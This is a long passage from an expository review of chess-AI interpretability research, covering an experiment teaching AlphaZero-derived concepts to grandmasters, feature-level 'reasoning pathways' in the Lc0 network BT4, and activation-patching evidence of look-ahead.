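Schut and colleagues tried to teach 13 of the concepts that survived filtering to four of the strongest chess players in the world. One was Vladimir Kramnik, McGrath's co-author. The others were Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world champion in blitz, and Dommaraju Gukesh, a teenager who went on to win the world title in December 2024. They wanted players this strong because they suspected that only people at the edge of human chess knowledge could learn ideas beyond it. Testing top players also has a practical advantage, because a weaker player might improve by learning something that every champion already knows.

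### How the experiment worked

Each player got three or four concepts, and no two players got the same set. The puzzles were prototypes of those concepts. The experiment had three phases:

1. **Baseline.** The player had two hours to solve four puzzles for each concept, which makes 12 or 16 puzzles.
2. **Study.** The player had one hour to go through the same puzzles again, now with the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred.
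3. **Test.** The player had two hours to solve new puzzles for the same concepts, again about four for each.

AlphaZero's lines were the only explanation the players received. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, so they had to work out the common ideas from the moves. They had an hour for three or four concepts, or 15 to 20 minutes for each.

Players wrote down their reasoning along with their move, and an answer counted as correct only if the move matched AlphaZero's and the reasoning was right. This makes lucky guesses less of a problem, but a player who found a different move of equal strength would still get no credit.

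In the published article, Schut and colleagues report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. That total counts the baseline puzzles twice, because players saw them again in the study phase, so each player saw 24 to 32 different positions.

### What the scores show

The published article gives the scores without saying which player got which.

| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
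| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 15 in the fourth row is probably a misprint for 16. The article lists that player's gain as 6 percentage points and the preprint gives the final score as 44 percent, and both figures fit 7 of 16. With that correction, the combined score after studying would be 24 of 52, or 46 percent.

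All four players improved. If studying had no effect, the chance of this would be at most 1 in 16. The player who started lowest gained the most, and the one who started highest gained the least. This is weak evidence about who benefits from the teaching, because someone who was unlucky in the first phase tends to improve more in the third even without learning anything.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Players did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which matches the table's 11 extra puzzles across 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times the standard error.

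That standard error is too small for the reported results. The least spread-out set of results that fits has five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three ties and two losses of one, and even this set has a standard error of about 0.32. This gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 extra puzzles out of four, and a p-value of about 0.02. So the improvement probably isn't just luck, but it could be anywhere from slight to very large.

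Before any teaching, the players found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, and player 4 found it in more than a third. Some of these ideas were therefore already accessible to at least one human.

### A detour that makes a queen sacrifice work

For one of the concepts, the player solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying and 2 of 4 after. The concept's best-known puzzle is the Bg5 position, which the player got wrong in the baseline phase and then studied.

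White has a bishop to develop. The player put it on e3, a natural square because the bishop helps control the centre from there. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, then retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. White seems to have wasted a move, and the only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4. That knight had stood between Black's bishop and White's queen, so the bishop now attacks the queen. Most players would save the queen, but White captures the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and then captures the bishop.

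On the usual scale, a queen is worth 9 points, a knight or bishop 3 and a pawn 1. White has given up the queen for a knight, a bishop and the pawn on d4, which are worth 7 points together. White does not win the material back quickly or force checkmate. In return, Black's king is now vulnerable because the pawn is on h6. If that pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

There is another reason to play Bg5 besides the queen sacrifice. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess website Lichess, points out that after the immediate Be3, Black can exchange a pair of knights, move the other knight to h5 and push a pawn to f5, with a good position. That push is weaker with the pawn on h6. A player could find Bg5 for this reason without thinking of the sacrifice, and it isn't obvious whether that player should count as having learned the concept.

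Another puzzle for the same concept has White's king on b1. AlphaZero plays the queen to d2, a quiet move with no immediate threat. Five moves later, in one of its lines, White pushes a pawn from in front of the king to b4 and lets Black's queen take it with check. White also gives up two other pawns and a knight, and ends up better. The grandmaster missed Qd2 in the baseline phase too. After seeing the line, the player explained that the queen stops a black knight from coming to e4, protects a pawn on f4, and will be well placed if White later plays b4. The player called White's plan to play b4 "not natural".

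Both puzzles involve a quiet move that improves White's position and prepares a sacrifice whose benefits appear slowly. That description could also fit many positions where AlphaZero's exact move would be a mistake, and the player had to learn the difference from four examples.

### A concept that didn't get across

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes a failure with a concept that involves giving up material to gain space. A player gains space by advancing their pawns, which gives their own pieces more room behind the pawns and the opponent's pieces less. Strong players know this kind of trade well, so the lack of a human name for the idea can't explain the difficulty.

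It is hard to judge when giving up a pawn for more space is worth it, because the value of the space depends on the rest of the position. If Black's pieces are stuck behind their own pawns, White may be able to build up an attack over many moves. But if Black can exchange a few pieces, the remaining ones will have enough room, and White will be a pawn down.

The way the players studied may not suit this sort of concept. Every prototype is a position where AlphaZero's plan works, so a player sees four successful sacrifices and can't easily learn from them when a sacrifice would fail. A teacher would normally add a similar-looking position where the sacrifice fails and explain the difference.

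A low score doesn't prove that a concept is impossible to teach. Only one player studied each concept, so we can't tell whether the concept was hard, the player played badly that day, or the test puzzles were hard. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as another possible cause. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising answers may reject a good move because it looks too simple.

### Relating a new concept to known ones

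Schut and colleagues fitted a graph that gives some idea of what a vector means. Each node is a concept, either one extracted from AlphaZero or one that already has a human label, such as Stockfish's measure of space or the strategic theme of recapturing. Each link has a direction, a sign and a weight.

For the concept behind the Bg5 and Qd2 puzzles, the link *to* White's space is positive and the link *from* White's space is negative. Schut and her co-authors explain that the plan tends to increase White's space, which is easier when White has little space to begin with. The links to and from recapturing are both positive, perhaps because the plan often ends with White winning back material.

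The graph suggests a hypothesis that a researcher can check. If the concept is partly about gaining space, for example, it should be less useful in positions where White already has plenty. This hypothesis would have been harder to form from the puzzles alone, because the queen sacrifice stands out most in the Bg5 puzzle.

But "gains space and recaptures" describes many ordinary chess plans. It leaves out what made the puzzles surprising, such as the detour to g5 and the pawn pushed from in front of White's own king. The graph can only describe a new concept using the known concepts it includes, so whatever is new will be missing. Comparing the graphs of several extracted concepts would help. If most had the same links to space and recapturing, those links would reflect what good plans usually do and reveal little about any particular concept.

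### Did the players learn the concepts?

The experiment's biggest gap is that it had no control group studying other material. An hour with randomly chosen AlphaZero positions might have raised the scores just as much. Top players already learn from engines without concept vectors. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, by Bilalic and Vaci, linked the arrival of neural-network engines to better play.

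This could happen if the players learned to guess the engine's style. Suppose a hypothetical player hesitates in every puzzle between one natural move and two strange ones, and AlphaZero's move is always one of the strange ones. In the baseline phase, the player always picks the natural move and scores 0 of 12. After an hour of looking at the answers, the player notices that the natural move is never right. Picking one of the two strange moves at random should now give about 6 of 12. That improvement is slightly larger than player 1's actual gain, and it requires no understanding of the concepts.

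Some of these guesses would have been marked wrong in the real experiment, because the reasoning also had to be right. But a grandmaster can often find a sensible reason for a move once they are considering it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that elite players already do this all the time, so priming should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is plausible, but these players had still missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the baseline phase, so they could have improved a lot by changing what they looked for.

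*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt, that the players may already have known the concepts. It suggests that people often notice a familiar concept in a position but don't play the move because they miss something important further down the line. Weighing several ideas against each other is also often harder than finding them. If that happened here, the low baseline scores reflect AlphaZero's better calculation.

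This doubt weakens the claim that the concepts were new more than the claim that the players learned something. Seeing AlphaZero's lines can't have made anyone much better at calculating in an hour. If the gain is real, the players must have learned something about which moves to consider, though what they learned could have been general rather than specific to each concept.

The puzzles were split at random between the baseline and the test, so differences in difficulty don't systematically favor either phase. Luck still matters a lot for a single concept, though. Suppose a concept has eight puzzles, of which any grandmaster would solve four and none would solve the others. A random split puts at least three of the easy ones in the test about 24 percent of the time. The player's score then rises from 1 to 3 out of 4, or from 0 to 4, although they learned nothing. Equally large falls are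 just as likely, so these chance differences tend to cancel out over 13 concepts. They are one reason the confidence interval is so wide and the result for any one concept means very little.

Schut and her co-authors have other evidence for their claim. When they taught a weaker version of AlphaZero, concept prototypes worked better than random positions, although the student then improved on random positions too. The grandmasters also praised the ideas as "clever" and "something new", and called one a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Such comments from world champions are good evidence that the positions were interesting and that AlphaZero's moves surprised the players. They are weaker evidence of learning, because a player can admire one solution and still fail to find the next.

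The small sample is understandable, because the four players rank in the top 0.004 percent of internationally rated players and each gave about five hours to the study. Giving each player different concepts was reasonable for a first attempt, since nobody knew beforehand which concepts people could learn, but it meant that no two players could be compared on the same concept. In the abstract of the published article, Schut and colleagues call the work a preliminary study and a proof of concept. I would conclude only that four elite players got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after an hour with its analysis, and that the concept vectors may or may not have been the reason.

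No one seems to have published a replication with other players. The 2025 article reports the same experiment as the 2023 preprint, so the two don't count as separate evidence. Neither reports whether the players remembered the ideas later or used them in their games. The players' individual answers aren't available because of data privacy, so outsiders can't recheck the scoring.

### An experiment that would settle it

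The most useful change is to include concepts that the players did not study. The same change would improve the student-network test. Half of the players study concept X and the other half study concept Y, with equally surprising puzzles and the same amount of time. Everyone solves puzzles for both concepts before and after studying. Guessing the engine's style should help about equally with X and Y.

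Suppose players go from 25 to 50 percent on the concept they studied, and from 25 to 45 percent on the other one. Then 20 of the 25 percentage points they gained are general improvement, and only 5 come from studying the particular concept. If they stay at 25 percent on the other concept, the whole gain comes from the concept they studied. The four grandmasters' scores are compatible with either result. A third group, studying random AlphaZero positions, would show whether the concept vectors help at all.

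The number of players needed depends on how much of the original gain was general. If none of it was, players would solve about 46 percent of the puzzles on studied concepts and 25 percent of the others. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires about 78 answers of each kind, or seven players who each attempt 12 test puzzles of each kind. If half of the gain was general, the scores would be about 46 and 36 percent, and the test would require about 375 answers of each kind, or 32 players. The actual requirements would be somewhat higher, because answers from the same player tend to be similar.

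Recruiting 32 world champions is impractical, but ordinary grandmasters and strong masters would be enough to test whether people can learn the concepts. A few elite players could then judge whether the concepts that players learned are new. Schut and colleagues warn that a different group of players may need to be taught differently. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, whose responses would show them why their preferred plan fails.

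Some smaller changes would remove other explanations:

- **Swap the puzzles.** Half of the players get one set of puzzles before studying and another set after, and the rest get them in the opposite order. If one set is harder, the effect cancels out.
- **Add decoys.** Some test positions should look like the concept but have a natural move as the best answer. For the Bg5 concept, this could be a position where provoking h6 helps Black. A player who has merely learned to distrust natural moves will get these wrong.
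- **Score the moves independently.** A second engine can identify moves that are as good as AlphaZero's, so that players get credit for them. Whoever judges the written reasoning shouldn't know whether an answer came from before or after the study phase.
- **Test again later.** A month is long enough for a player to forget particular positions and lines. Positions that need a given concept will be rare in anyone's tournament games, so it would be better to have the players start from chosen positions and play them out against an engine.

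Players who did well could also try to teach the concept, in their own words, to someone who has never seen AlphaZero's lines. If the second player then does better on new puzzles and avoids the decoys, people can teach the concept to each other without AlphaZero. This would also give researchers a description of the concept that a person can use, which neither the vector nor the graph provides.

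## Following features through the network to a move

Schut and colleagues showed AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters without needing to know how the network computes them. Tracing that computation is the problem Nanda graded hardest. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues attempted it for whole moves in the Lc0 network BT4 by replacing both main parts of each layer with units that a person might be able to interpret.

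### More features than neurons

Each of BT4's 15 layers has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each square separately. The MLP computes intermediate numbers, called neurons, and combines them into an output. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to trace a move by labeling each neuron and following the connections.

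The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose *f*₁ is 1 when a fork is available and *f*₂ is 1 when the king is in check, and the network has only one number to store them in. It can store *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Then ReLU(*h*) recovers *f*₁ and ReLU(−*h*) recovers *f*₂, unless both features are present and cancel out. If each feature is independently present in one percent of positions, this happens once in 10,000 positions.

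A linear probe can explain at most half of the variance in either feature, although the network can use both almost perfectly. Superposition also depends on features being rare, which is why methods for undoing it look for sparse features.

A neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that even if a network gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, each neuron would still respond to several features if those directions didn't line up with individual neurons.

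### A substitute for the MLP

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP. For one square, let **x** be the 1,024 numbers that enter the MLP. The transcoder computes:

**z** = TopK(**W**<sub>E</sub>**x** + **b**<sub>E</sub>)

**ŷ** = **W**<sub>D</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>D</sub>

TopK keeps the *K* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training brings **ŷ** close to the MLP's real output. Lin and colleagues used 16,384 features per layer and let 30 be active on each square.

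The sparse autoencoders described earlier reconstruct a layer's activations from the activations themselves. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so each feature links a pattern in the MLP's input to a direction in its output. If a feature for "enemy knight" has an activation of 3, it adds 3 times its direction (a column of **W**<sub>D</sub>) to the output, and a researcher can remove exactly that amount.

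Using transcoders instead of autoencoders doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two at six places in an image generator, and transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output about as well as autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly better.

### A substitute for attention

An attention head gives each square a set of weights over all 64 squares and uses them to average information from those squares. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that heads also have a superposition problem, in that one head may do several jobs and several heads may share one job. They cite an attempt to interpret every head in the small language model GPT-2, which failed for more than 90 percent of the heads.

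Their solution is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which replaces the heads with thousands of units that each carry a single number between squares. For each unit:

**A** = softmax((**xW**<sub>Q</sub>)(**xW**<sub>K</sub>)ᵀ / √*d*)

*v*<sub>j</sub> = **w**<sub>V</sub> · **x**<sub>j</sub>

*z*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>

Here **x** holds the activations of all 64 squares, and *d* is the number of columns in **W**<sub>Q</sub>. The softmax turns each square's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so *A*<sub>ij</sub> is how much square *i* attends to square *j*. The value *v*<sub>j</sub> is the single number taken from square *j*. The unit multiplies a fixed direction **w**<sub>O</sub> by its activation *z*<sub>i</sub> and adds the result at square *i*. As with the transcoder, only the 30 most active units on each square contribute in BT4.

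The terms of the sum show where the information came from. Suppose a unit at h7 puts a weight of 0.8 on d3, which has a value of 5, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over squares with a value of 1. Its activation is 4.2, and 4 of that comes from d3.

Lorsa is better at showing what attention moved than why. Each unit carries one number, but its attention weights still come from many dimensions, and in He and colleagues' design, groups of units share the matrices that produce them. Circuit studies of language models often don't explain the attention weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, holds them fixed at their values for the input being studied. Another approach is to retrain the network to attend to less. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a GPT-2 retrained this way needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended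 tokens to account for 90 percent of the influence between features. But the resulting explanation is of the retrained network, so someone would have to check that a chess network still played the same way after retraining.

### Building a reasoning pathway

Lin and colleagues call their diagrams "reasoning pathways". Each one shows the features that affect a particular move in a particular position, with links between features that affect each other. To test a feature, they change the network's activations **h** at the layer where it writes:

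**h̃** = **h** + α*a***w**

Here *a* is the feature's activation and **w** is its direction. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the position and list the active features. With 30 on each of 64 squares in each of 30 substitutes (two per layer), there can be 57,600.
2. Remove the features one at a time, record how much the probability of the move changes, and keep those with the largest effects. The main example keeps 200.
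3. For every pair of these features in different layers, remove the earlier one and measure the percentage change in the later one's activation.
4. Drop links weaker than 10 percent, and group features with similar meanings to make the diagram readable.

Since the edits are made in BT4 itself, a change in the move's probability is a real effect on the network. The substitutes only determine which edits to try, so an effect they don't capture won't appear in the diagram, even if it strongly affects the move.

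Removing one feature at a time can also miss important information. If two features record that a bishop guards h7, and the network needs only one of them, removing either will change very little, so both could fall outside the top 200.

### Why does the network hesitate over a checkmate?

In the main example, White can checkmate with Qxh7+. The queen moves from h3 to h7, where the bishop on d3 protects it from Black's king. Black's rook on f7 can't capture the queen because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way.

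BT4 gives this move only 28.8 percent. It gives 35.8 percent to fxg7+, in which a pawn captures the knight, and 26.1 percent to Qxd7. This is very unusual, since BT4 solved 99.6 percent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles from Lichess without search. Lin and colleagues made several changes to find out what affects the move:

| Change | Probability of Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three Lorsa features at h7 from attending to d3 | 23.4% |
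| Subtract those three features twice (α = −2) | 0.7% |
| Copy "defended by a rook" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature at g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Subtract the "queen exchange" feature at h3 twice | 32.4% |

Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. The first change cut this connection, which sharply reduced the features' activations and lowered the probability of Qxh7+ by 5.4 percentage points. So BT4 does move information about the bishop to h7 and use it in choosing the move. But we might expect a much larger drop, since the mate is impossible without the bishop.

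Lin and colleagues attribute the small drop to features in different layers doing nearly the same job, which lets the network manage without some of them. The three features write in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and random features average 0.17. But the experiment cut all three at once, so their similarity to each other can't explain the small drop. The explanation would work only if the network had further duplicates elsewhere.

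Subtracting the features twice is meant to deal with duplicates, but the result is ambiguous. Suppose the three features add 3 units along a shared direction and undiscovered duplicates add another 3. Subtracting the known features twice takes the total from 6 to 0, as intended. If there are no duplicates, it takes the total from 3 to −3. The network may never have been in such a state, so its output could be unpredictable.

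Elsewhere, Lin and colleagues defend their method by showing that the effects of single features are roughly proportional to α. If that held here, doubling the first effect would leave Qxh7+ at about 18 percent, not 0.7 percent. One way to settle the matter would be to find the other features that write in this direction and remove them all, once each. Twice subtracting three unrelated features of the same size would also help, by showing how much damage that does.

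The rook experiment is easier to interpret. One Lorsa feature in the first layer is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It is active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7, behind the knight. Copying its activation to h7 lowered the probability of Qxh7+ to 9.3 percent. The change also switched off four later features at h7, including one for a knight blocking a rook's protection and one for a queen attacking with the help of a diagonal. A feature for a square where the queen can give checkmate lost 31.5 percent of its activation.

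This is good evidence that BT4 checks whether the rook defends h7, because the edit changes one specific fact and the probability moves in the right direction. The feature's label may be slightly wrong, though, because the rule for checking it involves an enemy knight. The feature may stand for "a knight that a rook defends", and copying that to a square with a pawn on it would give the network contradictory information, which could lower the probability for a different reason. Copying another feature to h7 would show how much disruption alone can change the probability.

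Third, and most surprisingly, removing the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raises the probability of Qxh7+ to 90.6 percent, even though the pawn has no part in the checkmate. Taking the pawn off the board has almost the same effect, which confirms that BT4 uses this feature to represent the pawn.

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overvalues its defences. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and removing the pawn feature reduces a "queen exchange" feature on that square by 37 percent. They think the network then treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it. But this link explains very little of the effect. Subtracting the queen-exchange feature directly, even twice, raised the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62. It also made Qxd7 slightly more likely, whereas removing the pawn feature cut the probability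 of Qxd7 from 26.1 to 0.3 percent.

They tested a second link, involving a feature for an enemy rook or queen threatening check. Removing the pawn feature made this feature disappear from g2 and appear on g7. Copying it to g7 in the original position lowered fxg7+ by 3.2 points, whereas removing the pawn feature lowered it by almost 35 points.

The scores behind the probabilities suggest a simpler account. Removing the pawn feature raised the score of Qxh7+ by 1.5, but lowered fxg7+ by 3.1 and Qxd7 by 4.2. Those two drops alone would have raised the probability of Qxh7+ to about 72 percent. So the main effect may be that the other moves become bad when the queen has no protection. AlphaZero's training formula gives the same reward for a win now as for a win in 20 moves, so a network trained this way may divide its probability among several winning moves. Sandmann and colleagues have studied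 Lc0 positions where the network finds the right move but plays another, but this may not be one of them. Comparing the value head's output after each of the three moves would help show whether BT4 made a mistake.

### How reliable are the labels?

How well a pathway explains a move depends on how accurately its features are described. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of 21 features and compared the squares that fit the rule with the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit its rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule that were active.

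| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Square where the top move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Squares that own bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square in a row that an enemy rook defends | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Queen exchange | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square where the top move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |

When the feature for the enemy queen's mating threats is active, there is such a threat about two times in three. This is impressive for something so rare, but the feature misses nine out of ten such threats. Lin and colleagues suspect that the dictionary has split some ideas into several narrower features. If so, the label is too broad, and the feature stands for a particular kind of mating threat that nobody has described yet.

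Three players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, also scored each feature from 1 to 5 for how consistent its active squares looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and BT4's own neurons 2.05. The Lorsa average was probably lower because the players didn't see which squares those features drew information from. The average complexity scores were 2.25, 2.54 and 1.45 respectively, so the neurons' low consistency score wasn't due to greater complexity.

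The ratings support the use of dictionaries, but the 21 features with rules were hand-picked from almost half a million. The ratings also lack a comparison with a bad dictionary. In a test described by Shi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures. If players gave features from such a dictionary a 3.5, a score of 4.15 would be much less impressive.

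### Do rival moves use the same features?

Lin and colleagues built pathways for the two most likely moves in many positions and kept the 100 most influential features for each. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 7.05 percent, so two moves typically share about 13 of their 100 features. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17 percent.

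The overlap fell to 1.63 percent when the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 8.39 percent when the two were close. It was 13.7 percent when both moves started from the same square. In positions with a strong preference, removing one feature from a pathway changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1 percent on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8 percent.

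Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. BT4's design partly explains it, because the policy head scores a move using the activations of the squares where the move starts and ends. Two moves that share no squares therefore have to rely on different places in the last layer, and the procedure counts the same feature on two squares as two features. In later layers, the influential features do gather on the moves' start and end squares. A more informative comparison would count a feature once wherever it appears on the board. If the network evaluated a bishop's attack on h7 and a rook's attack on d8 with the same features, it would be using the same methods in different places.

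### Does the pathway contain enough to produce the move?

Each substitute explains more than 60 percent of the variance in the output it imitates, with the Lorsa modules in the middle layers explaining the least. The pathway doesn't show the computation that the substitutes miss, but some circuit diagrams of other transformers do mark it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds an error node for the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a replacement score, the fraction of the influence from input to output that never passes through an error node. The same score would measure how much of Qxh7+ the named features account for.

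A stricter test keeps only the features in the diagram. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set everything outside a circuit to its average activation and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>nothing</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>nothing</sub>)

In chess, *m* could be the gap between the scores of two moves. Suppose the gap is 2 in the full network, 0 when every unit is at its average, and 1.8 when only the pathway works normally. The pathway's faithfulness is then 0.9. Setting the pathway's units to their averages and keeping the rest of the network normal should leave a value near zero. If it leaves 0.7, the diagram has missed another way the network chooses the move.

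Lin and colleagues changed one or a few features at a time. This shows that those features matter, but not that the 200 in the diagram are enough. Even an accurate substitute might compute its results differently from the original. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder may rely on shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar data.

Arora and colleagues' results also raise the question of whether dictionaries are necessary. When they traced how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, about 200 raw neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. With a good method for choosing the neurons, the neuron circuits were as small as those made from autoencoder features.

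In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many features in 13 language-model transcoders closely match single neurons. In late layers, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The remaining features varied more between training runs, which makes it harder to believe that each one corresponds to something in the network.

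However, neurons are bad at detecting rare, specific things. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for 1,500 particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to its phrase 75.6 percent of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. An unusual chess idea is probably more like a rare phrase than like verb agreement, so dictionaries may still be the better tool for finding one. BT4's neurons also did poorly in the human ratings, but those ratings didn't test whether a circuit made from neurons could explain a move.

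### Features that write to several layers

The three bishop features in layers 1, 7 and 8 suggest another improvement. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and later ones:

**ŷ**<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i≤j</sub> (**W**<sub>i→j</sub>**z**<sub>i</sub> + **b**<sub>i→j</sub>)

One feature could then replace several near-duplicates, which would make the diagram smaller and the test with α = −2 less necessary.

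In their Chessformer study, Monroe and colleagues trained a substitute MLP with 8,192 features, but only on the fourth and fifth of eight layers, because they had limited computing power and those layers had looked the easiest to interpret. Its error was 1.6 percent, far lower than that of BT4's substitutes. However, they report a sparsity of 0.90. If this means that a tenth of the features are active on a typical square, that is about 800 features, compared with 30 for BT4, and imitating an MLP is much easier with 800.

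Their sample of features is fairer than Lin's. They took the first 20 features from each layer, where the order is arbitrary, and published descriptions of 38. Six of these are "not interpretable" and a seventh is only partly interpretable. The rest include features for an enemy knight or bishop pinned to a rook at the edge of the board, and for a square where a pawn can advance to attack a bishop. One responds to "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", a mixture of the sort that dictionaries are supposed to separate. The descriptions are based on the positions where each feature is most active, so we don't know their precision or recall.

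They studied an early version of Maia-3, which predicts human players' moves, rather than Leela-CF, the strong engine network described earlier. Its features are therefore a poor place to look for ideas that humans lack, but they could be useful for comparison. If a feature in BT4 has no counterpart in a network trained to predict grandmasters' moves, it is a candidate for M−H, the knowledge only the machine has.

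### Could a pathway reveal a new idea?

The most promising example for people to learn from is a middlegame position where only the knight sacrifice Ne5 keeps White's advantage. BT4 gives the move a probability of 42.7 percent, while Lin and colleagues say that even a player rated over 2100 may prefer to develop the bishop with Bg2. In the pathway to Ne5, they find features for opening a line for White's rook, preparing Qf7+, supporting a later Bg2 and Black's expected reply Qe7. In another example, a mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice, they find features for the rook move that follows, which is in line with *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

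A strong player would recognise every idea behind Ne5, but could still learn something from the pathway about how to combine them. Lin and colleagues chose these examples because they could explain them, so they were less likely to choose one with an unfamiliar concept. They also report features they couldn't interpret. Some of those may be errors in the dictionary, and others may be ideas that no human has.

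The training data make such ideas harder to find. Lin and colleagues trained the dictionaries on about 12.5 million positions from human games on Lichess. With 30 active features per square, a dictionary has to use its features for what is common in those positions. If a plan almost never arises in human games, leaving it out barely reduces accuracy. Schut and colleagues found more dimensions in AlphaZero's activations on its own games than on grandmasters' games, which is some reason to think the choice of positions matters.

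The remedy is to train a second dictionary on games that Lc0 played against itself and look for features that the first one lacks. Some features would differ between the dictionaries anyway, given how much Shabalin and Piotrowski's features varied between training runs, so researchers would need at least two dictionaries for each set of games. A feature that appears in both self-play dictionaries and in neither dictionary trained on human games would be a good candidate to test on players.

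## Testing whether the network represents future moves

Lin and colleagues found some features in BT4 for a rook move that White could make only after sacrificing a knight. BT4 wasn't searching, so those features came from a single pass through the network. Either the network computed part of the line after the sacrifice, or the features appeared because the position resembled others where the same sacrifice works.

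Whether the network represents particular future moves or recognizes patterns matters for extracting concepts. If it represents particular moves, there is much more reason for the earlier worry that a vector fitted to a plan may stand for a calculation and not for an idea that works elsewhere. A pattern is also easier to teach, because a teacher can list the conditions under which it works.

Most of the evidence comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), in which Erik Jenner and colleagues studied T82, the Lc0 transformer described earlier, without its search. By look-ahead they mean that the network represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move. T82's policy head, like BT4's, scores a move from its starting square and its target square, where the move ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers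 store future moves in the same way, on the squares involved.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

In the main example, Black's king is on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White plays Ng6+, and Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the h-pawn (hxg6). This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate.

Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so Ng6+ is the first move, hxg6 the second and Rh4 the third. The first move's target square is g6 and the third's is h4. If T82 looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of Ng6+, even though h4 is empty and no piece can usefully go there yet.

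### Swapping activations between two positions

Activation patching tests this by running the network on two positions, the original and a slightly altered ("corrupted") one. The researcher copies the activations for one square at one layer from the corrupted run into the original run, then continues the original run. If the network now assigns the right move a much lower probability, the replaced activations held information that the network needed and that differs between the two positions.

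The choice of corrupted position decides what the test can detect. Removing White's queen would change activations all over the board and reveal little about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues wanted changes that ruin the move for a subtle reason, so they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters, against T82's 109 million, to rule out obvious ones:

1. Make a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square.
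2. Keep those where T82 gives the formerly best move less than 10 percent.
3. Drop those where the weak network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. The log odds of a move with probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a move at 10 percent can fall no lower than about 8.3 percent.
4. Drop those that make the position clearly better for the player, because some other move may have become very strong.
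5. From the rest, choose the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

In the Ng6+ puzzle, the altered square is h6. A pawn there blocks the h-file, so the rook can't give checkmate and White has lost a knight for nothing.

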